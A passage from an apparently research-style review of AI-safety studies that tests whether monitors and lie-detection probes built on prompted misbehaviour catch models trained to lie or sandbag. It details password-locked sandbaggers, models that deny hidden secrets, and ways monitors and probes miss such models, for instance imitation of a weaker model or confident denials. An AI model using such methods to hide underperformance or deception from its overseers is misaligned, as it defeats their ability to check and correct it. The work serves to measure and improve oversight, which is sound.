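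The prompted baselines are somewhat uncertain. Cooney and colleagues describe them as scores on the corresponding base models, but they don't match the separate results reported for those two models. In those results, the Did-You-Lie probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B and 0.88 on Qwen 3.6 27B, which would make its fall about 25 points instead of 16. Scores on a single model are also sensitive to details such as the probe's training instructions. Training the Apollo probe on the more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues raised its prompted score from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5. The drop on trained lies is too large for this uncertainty to fully explain, but differences of a few points between detectors don't mean much.

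### The same secret without the training

The fall could have come from the training or from the kind of lie. Denying a hidden policy is quite different from giving a wrong answer to a trivia question, and a detector might fail on such denials whether the model was prompted or trained to lie. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues gave the system prompts for the gender secret to a Qwen 3.5 27B that they had not fine-tuned. All the figures below are for this model, and the ranges cover the male and female versions of the prompt.

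| Detector | Balanced accuracy on prompted trivia lies | Balanced accuracy on the prompted gender secret | AUROC on the prompted gender secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.97 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.96 |

The Apollo probe lost 45 points without any training of the model. Training alone therefore can't explain the probe's failure on the organisms, and may have contributed little to it. The same is true of the unrelated-questions classifier.

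The most likely explanation is that the two prompted tests use their prompts differently. In the trivia test, the lies and the honest answers have different system prompts. In the other test, the researchers probably asked the prompted model the same questions as the organisms. If so, its lies about the user's gender and its honest answers about the user's age share one system prompt, and a detector that only recognises deceptive prompts can't tell them apart. Von Klinski and colleagues found that several probes did much worse, for a similar reason, when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

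For these two detectors, the control supports the second premise in a modified form. Their scores on prompted trivia lies overestimated how well they would do on another lie, probably because the lies and the honest answers followed different prompts. A tester can remove this artefact without fine-tuning by putting the same prompt before both.

The Did-You-Lie probe provides better evidence for an effect of training, because it held up when the secret was prompted but got worse when the secret was trained. Cooney and colleagues say in their main discussion that this is consistent with fine-tuning being the cause, but in an appendix they attribute the drop specifically to fine-tuning. The more cautious claim is better supported, since the control covers one behaviour on one model.

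It is also unclear what the fine-tuning did. It may have changed how the model represents its own lies, so that the probe no longer detects them. Or the important change may be that the instruction is gone. The prompt for the gender secret tells the model to deny its knowledge even if pressed, and the probe was trained on models instructed to double down, so on the prompted model it may be detecting obedience to the instruction. The prompted score is too optimistic in both cases, but the cause is an artefact of prompting only in the second.

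An easy and useful test would be to rerun the probe on the trained organism with the original system prompt restored. If the score returned to around 0.85, the missing instruction would be the better explanation. If it stayed low, the fine-tuning must have changed something else.

### Why the judge held up

The chain-of-thought judge had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, by far the best of the four. But it too did worse on them than on prompted trivia lies, where it scored 0.97 and 0.95 on the two base models.

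The test's design partly explains the judge's lead. The system prompts told the model to state its secret in its reasoning, and the researchers then fine-tuned the organisms on that reasoning. They discarded any test conversation in which the organism's reasoning did not show the secret. The judge read the same reasoning. In a typical case, the organism writes that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender, so the judge only has to notice the contradiction.

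Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe a circularity behind it. To label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a way of detecting the lie. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can already detect, and a detector that works like that method has an advantage. If Cooney and colleagues had verified the beliefs with an activation probe, the probes would have benefited instead.

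The judge depends heavily on this text, as its results on models that don't reason in writing show. On prompted trivia lies, its balanced accuracy was 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5.5 Pro could presumably identify many of the answers as wrong, but a wrong answer could just as well be a mistake. The 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of how well a text monitor would detect a trained liar that kept its secret out of its reasoning.

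### A new kind of lie can be enough

A detector can also fail on unfamiliar lies from models that nobody trained to lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from ordinary models in 12 settings. In one, a chess assistant's prompt warns of a permanent shutdown if it plays too well. In another, the user holds a mistaken opinion, which pressures the model to agree. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, training them on half of the types of lie and testing them on the other half.

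The AUROC on the types used in training rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, close to what the two probes from Cooney and colleagues achieved on the organisms. These detectors are language models rather than probes, so the similar numbers may be a coincidence, but the result shows that a drop this large can occur without models trained to lie. Surface resemblance predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did. A detector trained on models denying one ability worked on chess players hiding another, while training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

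Hopkins and colleagues have doubts about their labels. They first labelled responses as lies based on signs such as the model changing its answer under pressure, and about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

Trained lies aren't always hard to detect, either. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used two settings with an unmodified Claude model and three with models trained to lie or conceal something. Their simplest method, asking the model whether its own statements were true, had an average AUROC of 0.82. One of the trained models solves maths problems properly only when the prompt contains a password. When the researchers asked it, without the password, whether its own wrong solutions contained falsehoods, the AUROC was 0.87.

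Wang and colleagues caution that they trained these models to lie, but not to defend the lies when somebody used the model as a lie detector. A model that learned to do both might be much harder to catch this way.

### Newer probes on the same organisms

The strongest and most recent evidence that trained lies are detectable comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). *Telling FIBS* tested new probes on the seven organisms that Cooney and colleagues had built on Qwen 3.6 27B, plus one new organism. The researchers trained the probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood, which in most cases contradicts something earlier in the transcript, so the researchers could label it without having to know what a particular model believed. Of the four probe designs, the axial probe makes the fewest assumptions about how a model represents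 concepts. It is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens, whereas the Apollo probe uses one layer.

After the organism's denial, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and take the difference between the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". If a topic raises both scores equally, the subtraction cancels its effect, which should reduce the threshold problem.

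The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms (the four with AuditBench behaviours and the new organism). It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths. The median was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the older probes. If better probes can recover this much performance, then much of the earlier fall was due to the detectors and was not an unavoidable result of training.

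The two medians aren't strictly comparable, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a lie only if a chain-of-thought monitor flagged it, and an honest denial only if the monitor did not. This removes doubtful cases from both groups and probably makes the test easier. They also did just as well with a much simpler method that uses no probe. It compares the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and to a denial in reply to the follow-up question, and its median AUROC was 0.91. Many of the organisms' secrets can therefore be detected from these probabilities, even though the organisms deny them. Without the same baseline on the original test, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the probes rather than from cleaner examples.

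The probe's low score on the maths organism may partly reflect wrong labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe works as intended there, because when asked, the organism may not believe that it underperforms. When they put an example of its deliberate underperformance in the context, the AUROC rose to 0.93. If they are right, many of the supposed lies were sincere. The organism's reasoning contradicted this, but training had taught it what to write there. But the explanation is convenient for people who built the probe, and the example may have raised the score in some other way, for instance by making the test more like the probe's training data.

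Their own organism allows a cleaner comparison. When its system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer hardware towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. When the prompt describes a free-tier user, it behaves normally. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. So the probe is not detecting the topic of the question. However, a model that changes its behaviour this completely would also pass an inspection that covered only its harmless behaviour.

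Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that no researcher had trained into a model for the purpose. Models developed in China often repeat their government's position on politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The test used only answers that another model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, and official positions may also come in a recognisable style that a probe could learn to detect. Still, these falsehoods are the closest example here to natural misbehaviour, and they were easier to detect than the gender secret.

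### How far the comparison reaches

All the trained organisms from Cooney and colleagues come from two versions of one model, and the seven that Hollinsworth and colleagues reused come from only one of those versions. The organisms were also distilled from prompted behavior, so Cooney and colleagues expect them to resemble a prompted model. They warn that lying which arises at some other stage of training could look quite different inside the model. Such lying could be harder to detect than the distilled kind, but the results on political falsehoods suggest that it could also be easier.

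Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Nobody has shown the same for trained lies. A more capable model may represent its own dishonesty more clearly, which would help the detectors on both kinds of lie, or it may just represent the instruction in its prompt more clearly, which would help only on prompted lies.

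Finally, Cooney and colleagues did not train any organism to get a low score from a probe, or tell the prompted models to keep their plans out of their reasoning. They propose contests in which one team builds detectors and another trains organisms to evade them. Such an organism might learn to answer the follow-up question with a confident denial, and the simple method that worked so well for Hollinsworth and colleagues would then probably fail.

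## Whether monitors built on easy examples catch hidden underperformance and subtler misbehaviour

Lying is hard to use as a test of the second premise, because researchers have to establish what a model believes before they can label its statements as lies. Underperformance is easier to check. If a model does badly on a test but much better once its prompt contains a password, it was performing below its ability, whatever it believed. The premise implies that if monitors catch prompted sandbagging because it is blunt or carries artefacts, they should do worse on sandbagging that comes from training.

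Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a contest between two teams that allows several comparisons of this kind.

### The contest

A red team of three or four researchers trained five models, some of which sandbagged. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made the models. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew was harmless. To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every other model, and support its accusations with evidence that satisfied a referee.

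The red team trained both sandbaggers from Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless they were given a password. Most of their mistakes are therefore copies of mistakes that the weaker model makes from lack of ability.

Cedar sandbags on nearly everything. During training, the red team pushed its next-token probabilities towards those of the 8B model, or towards those of the original 70B model if the text began with a password of three meaningless tokens. The password raises Cedar's score from 75% to 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, and from 31% to 58% on capture-the-flag tasks, where an agent has to find a string hidden in a computer system.

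Oak sandbags only on the capture-the-flag tasks, scoring 28% instead of 41%. Its password is the indentation of the tool list in its prompt. It underperforms with the usual four spaces and regains its ability with two. It fails mainly by writing tool calls in a format the software can't read.

The other three models were harmless, but the red team designed them to attract suspicion:

| Model | What it is | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
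|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on capture-the-flag tasks; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switches to Greek, Chinese or Arabic | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; Llama 3.1 8B padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and run activation probes. It classified one of the five models, Oak, correctly. That was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak on BIG-Bench Hard, where Oak wasn't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because of the rules for winning.

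In the second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models, and it classified two out of five correctly. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a stronger model restored its full performance, which exposed it as a sandbagger. But this method removes sandbagging rather than monitoring for it, and it also raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on one test.

### Invented mistakes and copied ones

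The blue team had prepared an automated scanner that searched transcripts for plans to sandbag and for remarks about being evaluated. To validate it, the team told models to sandbag and checked by hand that every transcript contained sandbagging. The scanner flagged 84% of these transcripts. In the contest, the team found nothing suspicious about Cedar, either with its tools or through its own reading, and its report named Cedar as the only model the team would deploy.

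The two results don't measure quite the same thing, so this is a less clear case of overestimation than it looks. The scanner looks for stated plans, and Cedar learned to reproduce the outputs of a model that had no plan to state, so there was little for the scanner to find. If Cedar imitated the 8B model perfectly, their transcripts would look the same, and a monitor that read only the transcripts would flag both models equally often. Its catch rate on Cedar would then equal its false positive rate on the 8B model, and developing it on better examples would not help.

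Yew has 73 billion parameters but behaves like Llama 3.1 8B, because it is that model with 300 extra layers that pass their input through unchanged. The blue team expected a model of Yew's size to be more capable, so it read ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as signs of sandbagging.

A practice game before the contest gives a better comparison, because the red team made two sandbaggers from different kinds of mistakes. To make the first, Tarun, it prompted models to write subtly flawed code, deleted the prompt and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the results. Cooney and colleagues made their liars with the same method, prompt distillation. To make the second, Beren, the red team fine-tuned the same base model on wrong answers from weaker models. The blue team put the probability of sandbagging at 91% for Tarun and 49% for Beren.

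Tarun's crude mistakes exposed it. It returned a table without its last row, stopped loops one step early and rounded to one decimal place when the task asked for two. Elsewhere it subtracted 1 from a variable, or multiplied a value by 10, for no apparent reason. The red team's prompt had described the kinds of error a beginner might make, ruled out arbitrary or suspicious ones and banned comments in the code. METR suspected that better prompts would make models much sneakier, but this careful prompt was not enough to make Tarun subtle. The red team's prompt was used with Llama models, though, and a frontier model might have done better.

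Training a model to imitate a weaker one doesn't guarantee subtlety either. Beren claimed that ice is a mixture of gases, and on capture-the-flag tasks it sometimes submitted a dummy answer without trying anything else. One of the models it learned from had only a billion parameters, and mistakes from a model that small look strange in an otherwise competent one. The red team trained Cedar to imitate only the 8B model, matching its probabilities as well as its words.

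A comparison between two models by one team is limited evidence. Tarun also sandbagged more narrowly than Beren. It scored about 30 points higher than the 8B reference on capture-the-flag tasks but about the same on coding, and the blue team noticed this inconsistency. The transcript tool was unreliable by itself. It returned 13 hits for Tarun on capture-the-flag tasks, where Tarun wasn't sandbagging, and 61 for a harmless model on the same tasks. The team identified Tarun by reading the flagged transcripts and recognising mistakes that no model would make by accident.

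Still, both Tarun and Beren are fine-tuned, and neither is told to underperform. They differ in where the mistakes in their training data came from. This supports the second premise for monitors that read transcripts, because mistakes that a capable model invents on request are easier to recognise than real ones. But it counts against the third premise, because Tarun's mistakes were still blunt, like the prompted ones, after the instruction was gone.

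### Probes that learned from prompted dishonesty

Activation probes had looked promising in earlier work on prompted sandbagging. Bloom and Taylor (2025) told small open models to underperform in *White Box Control at UK AISI Update on Sandbagging*. Language-model monitors that read the chain of thought seemed to get worse as tasks became harder, while deception probes did consistently very well.

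The blue team used nearly the same probes in the contest. Like the Apollo probe, these were trained on prompted dishonesty, and the team ran them on models trained to sandbag.

The probes worked on Cedar. Across many of the tests, their scores were higher on Cedar without its password than on the 8B reference, and also higher than on the original 70B model and on Cedar with the password. This last difference remained when Taylor and colleagues accounted for whether the answers were correct. The one odd result was in tic-tac-toe, where the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered. Cedar's prompts contained no order to deceive, so the probes must have learned more than how to recognise such an order.

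The probes failed on Oak, giving no higher scores when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. The scores also didn't rise when the blue team told Oak to sandbag as a check on the probe, so the gap between prompted and trained misbehaviour doesn't explain the failure. That test correctly indicated that the probe would be useless on the trained behaviour, but the team ignored it. Training Oak to use double negatives may have disrupted the probe. Oak also doesn't have to state anything false to send a malformed tool call, which gives a deception probe less to detect.

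The blue team didn't rely much on the probes for Cedar either. The double negatives set them off on harmless Baobab, as the red team had intended. Maple's scores looked high because the team had calibrated them on a small set of simple chats, and they no longer did with a larger, more varied set. The lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested had a similar problem with thresholds. Even a probe that picks up a real signal is of little use if people can't tell which of its alarms to believe.

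### Probes trained on prompted sandbagging

After the contest, when the answers were known, Taylor and colleagues trained probes on prompted sandbagging itself. This is the study's most direct test of whether a monitor built on prompted examples catches models trained to sandbag.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B all 1,319 questions from one part of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, under two system prompts. In one, they asked the model for the best possible answers. In the other, they asked it to imitate a very bad AI and score as close to zero as it could without making its mistakes obvious. They made the prompts equally long so that a probe couldn't tell them apart by word position.

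The model scored 82.34% with the helpful prompt and 61.41% with the sandbagging prompt, even though the sandbagging prompt asked for a score near zero. If the researchers had labelled every answer under that prompt as sandbagging, more than 60% of their positive examples would have been correct answers, much like the lies in Kumar's experiment that turned out to be true. They therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the helpful prompt and incorrectly with the sandbagging prompt. The drop of 20.93 points means there were at least 276 such questions. The researchers trained each probe on 300 filtered samples.

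Even after filtering, some examples labelled as sandbagging could be ordinary mistakes. The model got about 18% of the questions wrong even when it was trying, and it may accidentally miss a question it answered correctly before. A second run with the helpful prompt would have shown how many of the sandbagging examples could be such mistakes. The filter also leaves only wrong answers in the positive examples and only right answers in the benign ones, so a probe could learn to detect wrong answers instead of sandbagging.

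The blue team avoided two problems by collecting the examples from a weaker model it trusted instead of the model under test. It could never be sure that an unknown model was trying, so answers it labelled as benign might already have been sandbagged. Models also respond very differently to instructions to underperform, and some of the harmless ones even did slightly better with them. The team then ran the weaker model's transcripts through Cedar and Oak and trained each probe on the activations of the model reading them.

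This fixes the labels on the text but may not fix the activations. Cedar learned to imitate Llama 3.1 8B partly from GSM8K questions, and it does so whenever the password is missing. When it read the honest GSM8K answers, it may already have been in the state the probe was supposed to detect. That state would then be present in both groups, and the probe would learn to ignore it. Taylor and colleagues warn in general terms that this can make a sandbagging model's scores look too low. Training the probe on Cedar with its password would be an easy check, although a real auditor wouldn't have the password.

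The results for the two models were quite different:

| Comparison | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| With Llama 3.1 8B | Higher on capture-the-flag and tic-tac-toe, but not on BIG-Bench Hard | Lower throughout, even on the validation data |
| With the same model after it gets its password | Consistently higher | No difference |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that these probes would have been about as useful as the deception probes. The figures for Cedar come from the final layer, and the probes were less effective in the middle layers. Training on the right kind of misbehaviour had no clear advantage over training on prompted dishonesty.

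Comparing Cedar with and without its password is more informative, because the model is the same in both conditions. The result suggests that prompted and trained sandbagging share some signal in Cedar. But Cedar also makes more mistakes without its password, so a probe that had only learned to detect wrong answers would show the same pattern. That would also explain why Cedar did not stand out on BIG-Bench Hard, where it is right 75% of the time and the 8B model only 61%. It would not explain the capture-the-flag result, where Cedar scores higher than the 8B model on both the task and the probe. Analysing correct and incorrect answers separately, as the researchers did for the deception probes, would help show whether the probe detects more than wrong answers.

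Comparing scores between models can also mislead. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested sandbagging detectors based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed transcripts from several models, but only 2% when all the transcripts came from one model. They had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, and could tell two models apart even when both were being honest. The same could happen to a detector trained on MALT's sandbagging runs.

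### Adding noise to the weights

Another method, adding random noise to a model's weights, showed a much larger gap between prompted and trained sandbagging. If sandbagging depends on a delicate mechanism, the noise might break it and improve the model's performance. Taylor and colleagues divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. For models they had told to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2. For Cedar and Oak, it averaged 1.09 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well.

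Some of this gap comes from how far each model was underperforming. Cedar scores 75% on BIG-Bench Hard without its password and 90% with it, so fully restoring its ability would give a ratio of only 1.2. Even on capture-the-flag, where it underperforms most, the ratio would be 1.87, so Cedar could not reach a ratio of 2 unless the noise made it better than it is with the password. A prompted model that deliberately fails most of a test has much more room to improve.

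Depth doesn't explain everything, because an average of 1.09 is also well below what full recovery would have produced on most of the tasks. The noise seems to have disrupted an instruction more easily than a trained habit. However, the ratio also rose when the researchers gave the models their passwords, and it correlated with how far a model fell short of its original performance, whatever the reason. The method may therefore detect lost performance in general, and prompted sandbagging may just have been the most extreme case.

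### From explicit to implicit misbehaviour

Prompted and trained examples could also differ in how openly the misbehaviour appears. If prompted examples are more explicit, it matters whether a monitor that learns from explicit misbehaviour can recognise implicit misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues tested this with AutoMonitor-Bench, but they did not compare prompted with trained misbehaviour, and most of their examples are neither prompted nor trained as those terms are used here.

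The 3,010 items form 1,505 pairs, each with a bad and a good response to the same request. Some of the explicit violations are answers that human raters judged worse than an alternative, and others are insecure programs with a secure counterpart. For sycophancy and bias, the researchers inserted a misleading cue into a question. They kept the response only if the same model had answered correctly without the cue and then switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested. For specification gaming, they wrote prompts with a loophole or a badly chosen goal but no instruction to cheat, and two experts had to agree that the model had exploited the flaw. Requiring agreement makes these labels more reliable but probably excludes the least obvious cases.

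Pairing the responses is a good precaution, because a monitor can't score well just by recognising suspicious requests. The 22 monitors were 12 proprietary and 10 open models, and the researchers mostly chose ones that cost less than $10 per million output tokens. The open models had consistently higher miss rates, but part of this difference may only reflect how readily each monitor raises an alarm, since there is a trade-off between misses and false positives.

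Yang and colleagues then tested whether training could help an open model catch up. They collected 153,581 further examples, mostly of kinds that are easy to produce in bulk, and kept the examples' solutions and reasoning separate from those in the benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, to label each response as misbehaviour or benign. Some runs used all the data, and others used a single type of misbehaviour to see whether the improvement carried over to the other types.

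The fine-tuned monitors improved mainly on misbehaviour similar to their training examples. The gains did not reliably extend to unseen and more implicit kinds. Hopkins and colleagues found similar results when they fine-tuned models to detect lies. So even a very large supply of easy examples may not teach a monitor to recognise subtle misbehaviour, and its score on easy examples can be misleading.

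The monitor in this experiment was small, and a larger one might generalise better from the same data. The result is also weak evidence about monitors without fine-tuning, which are the most widely used kind. A prompted language model can already recognise cheating to some extent, and its developers use examples mostly to choose the wording of its instructions.

### From invented transcripts to working software

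Storf and colleagues developed their monitors entirely on transcripts in which no software had run, then tested them on the 7,500 transcripts from agents in working software environments.

The development data came from two methods, both starting from a written definition of scheming. In the first, called STRIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a complete transcript in a single response, including the results of the tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how likely the transcript was to have come from a real environment, and Gemini revised it in response. In the second, called Gloom, one model acted as an agent instructed to pursue a misaligned goal, and another made up the results of its actions. Each method supplied 1,000 transcripts, half of which contained scheming.

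STRIDE transcripts have a median length of about 4,500 tokens, and the scheming is usually confined to a few tool calls. Gloom transcripts are almost five times as long and more often spread the scheming over many steps. Storf and colleagues stopped at 1,000 transcripts of each kind because more data barely changed the ranking of candidate prompts.

They then tried to improve the monitors' prompts with increasing effort. The simplest method was a sweep: they scored a range of prompts on the synthetic transcripts and kept the best. They also refined prompts by hand and with GEPA, an automated prompt optimiser. Monitors chosen on synthetic data alone did catch scheming in the working environments, so the synthetic transcripts must share some features with the real runs. But the sweep did as well on the new test set as the more elaborate methods. Further optimisation led to overfitting, in which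 the monitor became better suited to the synthetic transcripts but no better at catching scheming elsewhere.

This is another way easy examples can make a monitor look better than it is. A developer who kept optimising and looked only at the synthetic score would believe the monitor was still improving. Developers can avoid this mistake by keeping a separate test set from a different source, whether its positive examples are prompted or trained.

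The successful transfer doesn't show that a monitor built on prompted misbehaviour would catch trained misbehaviour, because the agents in the test set had also received secret instructions to misbehave. Storf and colleagues also checked by hand that every secret task fitted the definition they had used to generate the development data. The test set used real software instead of invented software, but the misbehaviour was of the same deliberately blatant kind.

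Of these three studies, only the sandbagging contest provides direct evidence about the difference between prompted and trained examples. That evidence comes from four trained sandbaggers, all built on Llama 3.3 70B. Measuring the difference would require making the same model underperform by the same amount on the same tasks, once through instruction and once through training.

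## What a test score says about a deployed model

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of prompted misbehaviour and 50% of fine-tuned misbehaviour. According to premise 4 of the overestimation argument, the 50% is closer to what the monitor would catch in deployment. That is true only if the monitor would catch less than 70% in deployment, since 70% is the midpoint between the two scores. If it would catch 80%, the prompted test gave the better estimate.

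The premise therefore needs evidence about natural misbehaviour, and there is very little. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues built generally scored lower on fine-tuned liars than on political falsehoods, the closest thing they had to natural lying. The two kinds of falsehood are very different, and a test on prompted liars might have been even less accurate, but a probe can evidently score lower on fine-tuned liars than it would on natural lying.

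### Bounds, forecasts and demonstrations

How closely a fine-tuned model's score should match deployment depends partly on why researchers built the model organism. They build worst-case organisms to be as hard as possible for a safety method to handle. Cedar, the sandbagger that the red team trained to get past the blue team, is an example. With constructed organisms, they try to match the model they are worried about as closely as they can, such as one that schemes to achieve a goal of its own, even if no company would train a model that way. For natural organisms, they make a realistic change to ordinary training, such as rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good to a monitor, and see whether a fault appears, as it did with emergent misalignment.

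Each purpose suits a different reading of a monitor's score:

| Reading | Usual organism | Claim | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | Worst-case | The monitor will catch at least this share in deployment | The monitor does at least this well on every type of deployed misbehaviour |
| Forecast | Constructed | The monitor will catch about this share in deployment | The test examples resemble deployed misbehaviour and come in similar proportions |
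| Demonstration | Natural | A model can come to misbehave like this, and the monitor can miss it | One correctly labelled example |

Showing that a monitor can fail requires the least evidence, because a single missed example is enough. When a monitor gave a score of 0 to the agent in MALT that had replaced the clock, this proved that a monitor can miss blatant cheating, however unusual the transcript was. But a single caught example is almost no evidence that the monitor will catch the next one.

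Premise 4 is about forecasts, but much of the evidence on trained misbehaviour comes from model organisms that researchers deliberately made hard to detect. So the blue team's failure on Cedar does not predict that auditors will miss most real sandbaggers. The lying models that Cooney and colleagues trained are hard to classify. They are not a worst case, because nobody trained them to evade a probe, and nobody has shown that they resemble a model that learned to lie in some other way.

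### The conservativeness argument

A tester who can't forecast a monitor's catch rate in deployment may argue for a lower bound instead. The conservativeness argument is that if a monitor catches 80% of test cases that are harder than any in deployment, it should catch at least 80% in deployment. Its main advantage is that the tester doesn't need to know the mix of misbehaviour in deployment. The overall catch rate is a weighted average of the rates for each type of misbehaviour, so if every rate is at least 80%, the average is too, whatever the weights.

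Calling one example "harder" than another is unreliable, because an example can be hard for one monitor and easy for another. In the sandbagging contest, the blue team at first suspected Oak (partly by luck) and not Cedar, while the deception probes detected Cedar and failed on Oak. If a tester had chosen Cedar as the hard case because people couldn't spot it, the probes' success would have led the tester to wrongly expect them to catch Oak too.

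The difficulty of a test case also depends on whether the monitor reads the chain of thought. A model organism that denies its secret in every answer but reasons about it openly is a hard case for a monitor that reads only the answers, but may be one of the easiest for a monitor that also reads the reasoning.

A bound also fails if attacks in deployment are harder to catch than those in the test. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the monitor and tasks fixed and measured miss rates from under 1% to over 20%, depending on which method produced the attacks.

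Testers can respond by making the examples even harder, but the bound then becomes less useful. At the extreme, a monitor would flag a perfect imitation of a weaker model only as often as its false positive rate, perhaps 5%. A tester could then truthfully report that the monitor will catch at least 5% of misbehaviour, which would not help a company decide whether to use the monitor.

Harder positive examples also don't make the false positive rate conservative. If the benign transcripts in the test are tidier than real ones, the monitor will raise more false alarms in use than in the test. The company may then have to raise the threshold, and the catch rate could fall below the supposed bound even though the misbehaviour is no harder to detect than expected.

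### Whether results on model organisms carry over

A test score can predict how well a monitor will work on deployed models only if the model organisms used in the test resemble those models in the ways that affect the monitor. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that researchers who test tools on organisms implicitly assume this resemblance. If the assumption were sound, the training method shouldn't matter much, as long as the resulting behaviour was the same.

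Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that the method used to train a quirk into a model greatly affects how well tools can discover it. They used seven methods to train 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points of a reference model. Then they tried to discover the quirks with four tools that read or alter a model's activations.

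One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on the trained models and 16.3% of the time on a second group of models, which learned a quirk only by imitating a trained model's answers. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order barely changed the results, so random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the differences.

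The training method that produced the hardest models varied with the tool, the quirk and the base model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data had mostly removed the traces that Minder and colleagues found. Here it lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. The most consistent finding was that models were usually among the hardest for the oracle if they got their quirk during a rerun of the base model's original training, with some of the data changed. This method is also the most realistic of the seven, which suggests that results on ordinary model organisms are too optimistic.

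Wang and colleagues found contrary evidence for at least one tool. They observed that training can damage an organism without changing how often it shows the target behaviour. Two of their organisms both showed it 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself. They then retrained 80 organisms from an existing collection with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the organisms whose general abilities recovered most, the hidden rule also became easier to find with the logit lens, a method that translates activations into words. Damage seems to have made the rules harder to find with this tool, so a hidden rule might be easier to find in a healthy deployed model.

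The two studies may disagree because they mostly use different tools. Wang and colleagues also analysed 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* and again found that the logit lens worked better on the less damaged ones, as measured by a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). But these 19 models differ in their quirks as well as their training, and a correlation can't separate the effects of the two. "Realistic" here also means only that the organism stays close to the model it came from. A model that became misaligned over months of training might not resemble any harmless original.

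Neither study tested monitors. Their tools had to identify an unknown quirk or rule, whereas a monitor reads a transcript in which the misbehaviour has already happened. If two model organisms produce similar transcripts, a monitor that reads text may score them alike, even if they were trained differently. Training differences are more likely to affect activation probes, which read a model's internal activations. The tools also worked best when they could compare an organism with the original model, and many deployed models have no harmless original.

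The difficulty with premise 4 is that there may be no single fine-tuned score. If a probe catches 80% of misbehaviour from one fine-tuned organism and 30% from another with the same behaviour, a prompted score of 60% lies between them, and the premise could be true of only one organism.

### How precise a score can be

Even a perfectly representative test set gives only an estimate. METR's best monitor had a catch rate of 87% for natural reward hacking, and MALT contains 103 natural examples. For a share p measured on n independent examples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

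1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 103) ≈ 0.065

The catch rate is therefore 87%, plus or minus about 6.5 percentage points. The miss rate could be anywhere from about 6.5% to 19.5%, and a company at the upper end would miss three times as many cases as one at the lower end.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations with 100 examples that CLT-based 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which needs no more data and here runs from about 79% to 92%.

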